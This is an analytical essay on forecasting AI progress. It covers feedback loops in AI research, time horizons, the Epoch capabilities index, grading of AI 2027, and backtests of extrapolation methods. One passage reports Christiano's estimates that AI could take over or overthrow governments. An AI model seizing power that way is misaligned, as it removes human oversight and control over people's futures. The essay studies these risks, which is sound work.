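Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI. Forethought calculated the last one by dividing the yearly improvement in typical algorithms (28%) by the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates (about 7%). The last two columns convert each estimate.

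| Field | R | Exponent r | Each doubling time compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% shorter |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 | 23% shorter |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 1.75 | 41% shorter |

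Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, but the estimate of R there has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, so progress might slow down even in this case. Forethought then adjusts the estimate upwards because methods such as fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and because measures of efficiency miss new abilities. Each of these two factors might double R, which leads to a best guess of about 1 to 4.

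All these fields improved while computing power was growing, and researchers used much of that power for experiments. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. In the growth equation, this puts r between 0 and 1.5, which covers everything from straight-line growth to an explosion. The range is too wide to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

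Researchers may be able to work around the shortage of experiments. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But nobody knows how much these methods can make up for the shortage, and Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their main model that only more computing power can speed up research.

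Whether R is above or below 1 also matters less in the first year than one might expect. If software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and R is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### From the time horizon to coding uplift

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has centred its forecasts on the feedback loop. Its original timelines model relied partly on the 10% rule, and titotal criticised that rule for largely determining the result.

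In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecasts for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" to earlier dates. It defines this as an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% time horizon that he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

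Even with both changes, a constant rate would be too slow for that date. If the 80% horizon starts at Opus 4.6's level of about 70 minutes and doubles every four months, it reaches a working year in September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. His forecast therefore still seems to rely on growth getting faster.

By August, the group had accepted that this was a weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how superexponential the time-horizon trend should be, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. They add that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

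Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, which measures how many times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI is no help, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the doubling time of the remainder. An uplift of 2, for example, would become 3, then 5, then 9 with each doubling. This ties the forecast more closely to AI research itself, but the data are partly people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are often unreliable.

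### Cotra's calculation

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave forecasters a new starting figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if AI has roughly doubled the company's overall rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Cotra first separates software from computing power. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, or grow three times as fast, for the total to double from two to four. If software used to contribute two thirds of the total, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the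 size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so the second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute doesn't speed up too, making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour, the square of the speedup. This result is sensitive to labour's weight. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, equal weights of 0.5 require about 6 times the labour, but a labour weight of 0.6 requires about 4.6 times and a weight of 0.4 about 10 times.

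The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so they need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about tenfold after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. She imagines each researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help more than having ten times as many staff because a larger team has to coordinate.

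Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But the polls also fit the earlier example, in which AI speeds up only 40% of the work, so even unlimited help with that part has little further effect. Cotra's model has no such limit, since a hundredfold increase in labour would still make software progress ten times as fast. The two models give similar results for late 2026 but very different ones for 2027, because only Cotra's assumes that abundant labour can make up for scarce experiments.

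Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more by default as it improves. If this compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But her third step implies that a constant tenfold uplift would not keep progress at its present pace, so the extrapolation holds only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

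### The forecast revisions of November 2026

Four days after Cotra's post, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's report that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Their forecasts concern two kinds of system:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
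- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all mental work, and could automate every white-collar job.

All the forecasters in the group now think the first will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi.

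The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
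| Use the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Much of the revision doesn't depend on extending the acceleration, because the first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. Their forecasts changed because the latest rate is higher than before. Someone who rejects an intelligence explosion would still have to explain why that rate won't last another year, or why extending it wouldn't lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher.

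The February date deserves less weight. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the simulations that match that speed-up means relying on a small, unusual subset from a model that had just predicted poorly. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates were later. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

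All of this also depends heavily on METR's figure for one company, and METR's staff would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, it would raise the pace to 1.24 times the historical rate instead of 1.7. Still, the report surprised people with very different expectations. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

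Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also gave new estimates in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a series of lectures, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This second estimate has no deadline and is about AI actually taking over, rather than only being able to.

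Christiano combines a rate forecast with the possibility of acceleration. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, judging by progress since 2018, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that are better than the best humans at everything. An intelligence explosion would make this happen sooner. He thinks progress must slow eventually but sees no evidence that it will within those four years.

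### Why the loop may be too weak

In September, before METR's report, Naam estimated the loop's present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where a loop needs 1 to sustain itself and more than 1 to run away. That is well below 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range for fixed computing power, though Naam and Forethought may define strength differently.

Naam accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive, and he expects it to improve itself autonomously at some point. He doubts that either would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because returns to research diminish even if no people are involved. A feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself and still make research faster, so a doubling of Anthropic's speed does not refute his view. But it is a larger effect than one would expect from a very weak loop. Naam says forecasters have repeatedly underestimated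 AI and that he could be doing the same.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam considers running many copies of AI at once. More agents get through many separate problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. In the growth equation this means a small λ. If λ were 0.2, for instance, progress would explode only if β were below 0.2. Naam says there are fewer experiments than he would like. They also test more copies of today's models, whereas the loop would produce better models as well.

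Naam's newest evidence, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is about real work. He says the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. This is better evidence about the rate of progress than the flat results up to July, although researchers may still be giving newer models harder tasks. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so his evidence doesn't contradict METR's findings about that company.

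Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. They use an economic model of self-improvement to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

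Rising costs don't rule out an explosion. Research needs also rise in Forethought's example of runaway growth, where the second doubling takes three papers instead of two. An explosion depends on whether the research needed for each doubling rises faster than the AI workforce that each doubling creates. Total spending doesn't measure this well, because it includes computing power, which would have to stay fixed in a pure software explosion.

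People also disagree about whether AI research resembles mathematics. Christiano argues that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that something similar could happen in machine learning, although that field is messier and needs more computing power. Patel makes the same comparison. Naam agrees that AI is becoming superhuman in formal mathematics, but he thinks this is because computers can check proofs almost perfectly. Much of AI research requires judging which expensive experiment to run, and the results may take weeks. The October results are therefore good evidence that AI can go from weak to excellent very quickly in a suitable field, but weaker evidence that AI research is such a field.

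Erdil remains on the cautious side. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040, but the possibility of an explosion within about two years widens the range of his forecast.

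### Deliberate pauses

None of these equations accounts for a decision to stop. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate is made on the same assumption. Both also want companies to slow down. If companies or governments followed that advice because of the forecasts, the predicted dates would pass without superintelligence, but this would not show that the loop was weak. thezvi also expects later dates if companies or governments limit the pace.

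A looser response could also change the shape of the curve. Forethought compares it to Covid, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. People might hold AI back when progress seemed too fast and let it speed up when progress seemed too slow, or governments might set a steady pace as an explicit target. Growth could then stay close to exponential for years, even though the equation makes an exponent of exactly 1 look like an unlikely coincidence.

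## Which extrapolation has worked so far?

We can now score many forecasts for 2025 and 2026, but not yet those for 2027. We can also apply the three projections to old data and compare the results with what happened. The retrospective projections below are new calculations from published measurements, not forecasts anyone made at the time.

### Projecting the Epoch index from three records

The best ECI score was 127.6 in April 2024, 142.7 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 150.0 in August 2025 (GPT-5). Suppose a forecaster had used those three records to predict the record in September 2026, 1.07 years later:

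- The level forecast stays at 150.
- For the rate forecast, the index gained 22.4 points in 1.33 years, or 16.9 a year. Another 1.07 years at that speed gives 168.
- For the acceleration forecast, the index gained 21.9 points a year over the first interval and 11.4 over the second. The middles of the intervals are 0.66 years apart, so the speed was falling by about 15.7 points a year, per year. By August 2025 it was down to 6.4. The forecast is 150 + 6.4 × 1.07 − ½ × 15.7 × 1.07², or 148.

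GPT-6 Astra set the actual record of 167. The rate forecast missed by one point, the level forecast by 17 and the acceleration forecast by 19. The acceleration forecast was also impossible, because its curve falls after peaking at 151 around the start of 2026, and a record can't fall.

The next table adds two projections from an earlier starting point, with GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 as the first record.

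| Records used | Target | Level | Rate | Acceleration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, April 2024, December 2024 | August 2025 | 143 | 149 | 166 | 150 |
| March 2023, April 2024, December 2024 | September 2026 | 143 | 159 | 227 | 167 |
| April 2024, December 2024, August 2025 | September 2026 | 150 | 168 | 148 | 167 |

The rate forecast came closest each time. The acceleration forecast for September 2026 dropped from 227 to 148 when one new record replaced the oldest one. Small differences in the data also change it. OpenAI released o1 to ChatGPT users on 5 December 2024 and to developers on 17 December, and using the earlier date lowers the forecast from 148 to 145. One edition of Epoch's table gives o1 a score of 142.3 instead of 142.7, which would raise the forecast from 148 to 150.

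The rate forecast did well partly because it averaged a fast interval and a slow one. A forecaster who used only the last interval would have predicted 162. A rate forecast made in April 2024 would have been much less accurate. The record had risen by only 1.8 points since GPT-4, and extending that slope gives 132 for September 2026, 35 points too low. Even the slope of 8.3 points a year since December 2021 gives only about 148. Epoch later found that the trend had broken at almost exactly that time, but neither slope indicated the break.

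OpenAI computes its own version of the index. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is close to the 16.9 points a year in the rate forecast.

### The same test on the time horizon

For the time horizon, the three starting points are GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and GPT-5 (214 minutes, August 2025). The target is Claude Opus 4.6, which came out half a year after GPT-5 and has a horizon of about 12 hours.

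On a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubled 5.9 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 2.5 times a year. The rate was 2.1 doublings a year before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.1 after, so this time the acceleration is positive.

| Projection | Doublings after GPT-5 | Horizon in February 2026 | Compared with 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 3.6 hours | 3.4 times too low |
| Rate, averaged since GPT-4 | 1.2 | 8.4 hours | 1.4 times too low |
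| Rate, last interval only | 2.0 | 14.6 hours | 1.2 times too high |
| Acceleration | 2.4 | 19 hours | 1.6 times too high |

The differences between the last three rows mean little. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and all three of those forecasts fall inside it. Only the level forecast falls outside.

METR's correction of March 2026 could reverse the ranking of the forecasts. The three starting values come from the January table, which predates the correction, while the 12-hour figure includes it. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20% and left those of the two older models unchanged, the rate forecast would fall to 6.4 hours and the acceleration forecast to 10.9, making the acceleration forecast the best of the four.

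The starting values are also uncertain in other ways. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for its newer task suite. The new values generally fell within the old intervals even though some moved by a third or more, so those intervals are wide. The test also starts in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult as they get longer. About three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were at task lengths below 30 minutes. Models may therefore have gained less ability in this first period than the doublings suggest, which would make the later speed-up larger than it looks here.

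### Published forecasts of the horizon

Forecasts made in advance are a harder test, because nobody could choose the method after seeing the answer. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published a doubling time of seven months and suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute time horizon, seven-month doublings give 3.1 hours in February 2026, a quarter of what METR measured, and four-month doublings give 7.2 hours. The change of task suite accounts for some of the shortfall, but the long-run rate was still too slow.

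Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She thought progress might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. One more doubling would reach her median, and even the slow trend of doubling every seven months would have produced it by September. In March she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12 hours literally.

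Some people, including Ryan Greenblatt, had expected too much progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments that developers would make very fast progress by greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite METR used at the time. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but without a large jump. Six months after GPT-5, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that Greenblatt's expectations for 2026 were too low.

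In its latest update, published on 20 November 2026, METR reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Extrapolating the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale therefore still seems to work for tasks that a program can check, but may be a poor guide to other tasks.

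### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), compare the actual pace of progress on each quantity with the predicted pace. They found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to around 75%, based on preliminary data.

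In the scenario, AI improves itself from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication (dividing both figures by 0.65), or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in later years, so in February they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

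The overall figure also depends on how they weight the predictions. They first average within categories, and the results range from 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, though they consider this a worse indicator. These are some of the components:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
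| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading AI company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The programming score had started at 72%, so models made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated, but by less, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the best score was 81%.

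The time horizon is harder to grade because the scenario's chart showed the wrong curve. It put the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, called this strong evidence against the superexponential model. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since acknowledged the error in the chart. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the chart's curve, but it slightly outpaced a central curve from the model behind it, at 1.04 times the speed. Still, matching a superexponential curve for less than a year doesn't show that doubling times will keep getting shorter.

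The scenario's most distinctive prediction is that AI progress will accelerate, mostly in 2027. Its predictions for 2025 mainly test its starting speed of progress, which was too high.

The group's later forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The group moved its dates earlier in April 2026, and slightly earlier again in August. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the original scenario.

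Within nine months, the same group went from judging actual progress to be well behind *AI 2027* to finding it ahead on the quantity that matters most to the scenario. The later finding rests on an uncertain estimate for one company, so it doesn't invalidate the earlier assessment. But the revisions suggest that forecasts based on acceleration can depend as much on the latest year of data as simple extrapolation does.

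### Experts who underestimated test scores

In 2021, Steinhardt organised a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system at the time scored about 7%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
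|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Forecasters in a contest expected scores on the MATH benchmark to rise by about six points, but they rose by 43. Extrapolating from the level, which predicts no change, would have been only slightly worse. MATH illustrates why straight lines fail near the bottom of a percentage scale. But in the same contest, image classifiers' resistance to deliberately altered pictures improved more slowly than the median forecast.

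In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later found that the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on that question and on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test). The AI experts had given them 24.6% on average. The institute saw a similar pattern on a newer panel in 2026, concluding from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

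These participants didn't have to extend a trend, and many probably relied on several kinds of evidence. Their record shows that careful people have often expected less from AI than it achieved on tests. It doesn't show that more aggressive forecasts are generally right. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred, and the most aggressive forecasts about driverless cars were wrong by years.

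### Driverless cars

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial taxi services by 2021. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these predictions came true on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a fully driverless service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of Phoenix.

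Most of these predictions were company promises rather than explicit extrapolations, but we can reconstruct a forecast based on the rate of progress. California requires companies to report disengagements, which occur when the software or the safety driver ends automatic driving during a test. Google's project averaged 1,244 miles per disengagement in its 2015 report and 5,128 in its 2016 report, a 4.1-fold improvement. The last column of the table extrapolates from that rate.

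| Year | Miles per disengagement | Rate forecast made in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 5,600 | 21,000 |
| 2018 | about 11,000 | 87,000 |
| 2019 | about 13,000 | 360,000 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | 1.5 million |

By 2020 the rate forecast was about 50 times too high, while a forecast of no change since 2016 would have been only six times too low. A longer window helps a great deal here. Extrapolating from 2018 at the average rate since 2015 would have given nearly 50,000 miles for 2020, which is fairly close to the actual figure.

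The measure is poor, because companies decide where to drive and have some freedom in what they count. In 2021 Waymo did far more of its testing on the difficult streets of San Francisco, and its figure fell to about 8,000 miles. The drop also illustrates the argument in *The AI Progress Paradox* that engineers discover harder problems as they solve easier ones. The trend on easy streets was a poor guide to performance on hard ones, and the time horizon could have the same problem when people apply it to messy work.

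METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to self-driving and other fields outside software. The data in those fields is coarser, so METR had to adapt the method, and it describes many of the benchmarks as less robust than its own. A constant doubling time in software is therefore no reason to assume the same doubling time in self-driving.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

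AI companies have begun to publish results on their own work, which is messier than a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, Naam estimates from the company's data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The equivalent at Google is about nine minutes. Horizons calculated from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer than these, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times longer.

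Naam's conclusion that real work progresses far more slowly than the extrapolations predict seems to depend on the 80% bar. As a rough check, we can fit a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates, placing each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range. On this fit, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because agents improved a lot on long tasks but hardly at all on short ones. If this is right, a forecaster who extended METR's trend would have predicted the growth of the 50% horizon roughly correctly but greatly overestimated the growth of the 80% horizon.

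A curve through two points is weak evidence, especially at 80%, which lies well outside the range of the data. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The averages also combine very different success rates, such as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

### Which curves people remember

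Most collections of past forecasts are biased because people choose which ones to include. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* awards mock prizes to people who predicted a plateau too early, including solar forecasters and Ge and colleagues. A list of trends that stopped, such as airspeed, would give the opposite impression.

Trends that continue get more attention, even when nobody deliberately selects them. Suppose there are 100 trends, and each has a one in five chance of ending in any two-year period. After six years, about 49 have ended. People still plot the other 51 but have mostly forgotten the ones that ended, so a newcomer could easily believe that trends rarely end.

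AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that models master most benchmarks soon after researchers introduce them. Researchers then write harder ones whose scores aren't comparable, so no single benchmark gives a long trend. Someone looking at speech recognition in 2013 could perhaps have predicted its scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve quickly after 2016. Indexes such as the ECI put different benchmarks on a common scale, but they can only cover abilities that somebody has built a test for.

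The two main measures were also created with hindsight. When METR published the time horizon in March 2025 and Epoch launched the ECI later that year, both organisations already knew roughly how models since GPT-2 or GPT-4 had performed. A measure on which those models formed a jagged line might have attracted much less interest. The points from before 2025 are therefore weaker evidence for a steady trend than the points since, even though they make up most of the plot. The same caution applies to the ECI projections above, because nobody could have made them in December 2024, before the ECI existed.

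Sceptics also pick memorable cases. People cite Musk's promise of a million robotaxis because it was so bold, but hardly anyone mentions the forecasters who underestimated progress on MMLU. The best protection against this selection bias is to record a forecast before the outcome is known and grade every item, including the dull ones, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did.

### How long the tests have lasted

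The level forecast fails soonest on these measures. A forecast that kept GPT-4's horizon fixed from March 2023 would have been about 200 times too low by February 2026. Over a few months, a level forecast can look reasonably accurate, and for miles per disengagement it was more accurate over four years than a forecast based on a badly chosen rate.

Rate forecasts have had somewhat longer tests. METR's seven-month trend can be compared with about 20 months of new data since its publication, and it underestimated progress. The longest ECI projection in the table above also covers about 20 months and had an error of eight points. These results are weak evidence about extending either measure for five years.

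Acceleration forecasts have the shortest track record. *AI 2027* has been graded on at most 15 months, all before the scenario's dramatic speed-up. Predictions of deceleration are not much older. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, so its deadline has not passed, although the ECI showed no sign of slowing by September 2026.

METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, so no one can have tested a projection of the time horizon over ten years, and the ECI record is even shorter. Long forecasts of other quantities will take years to resolve. Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on output, for example, runs to 2034.
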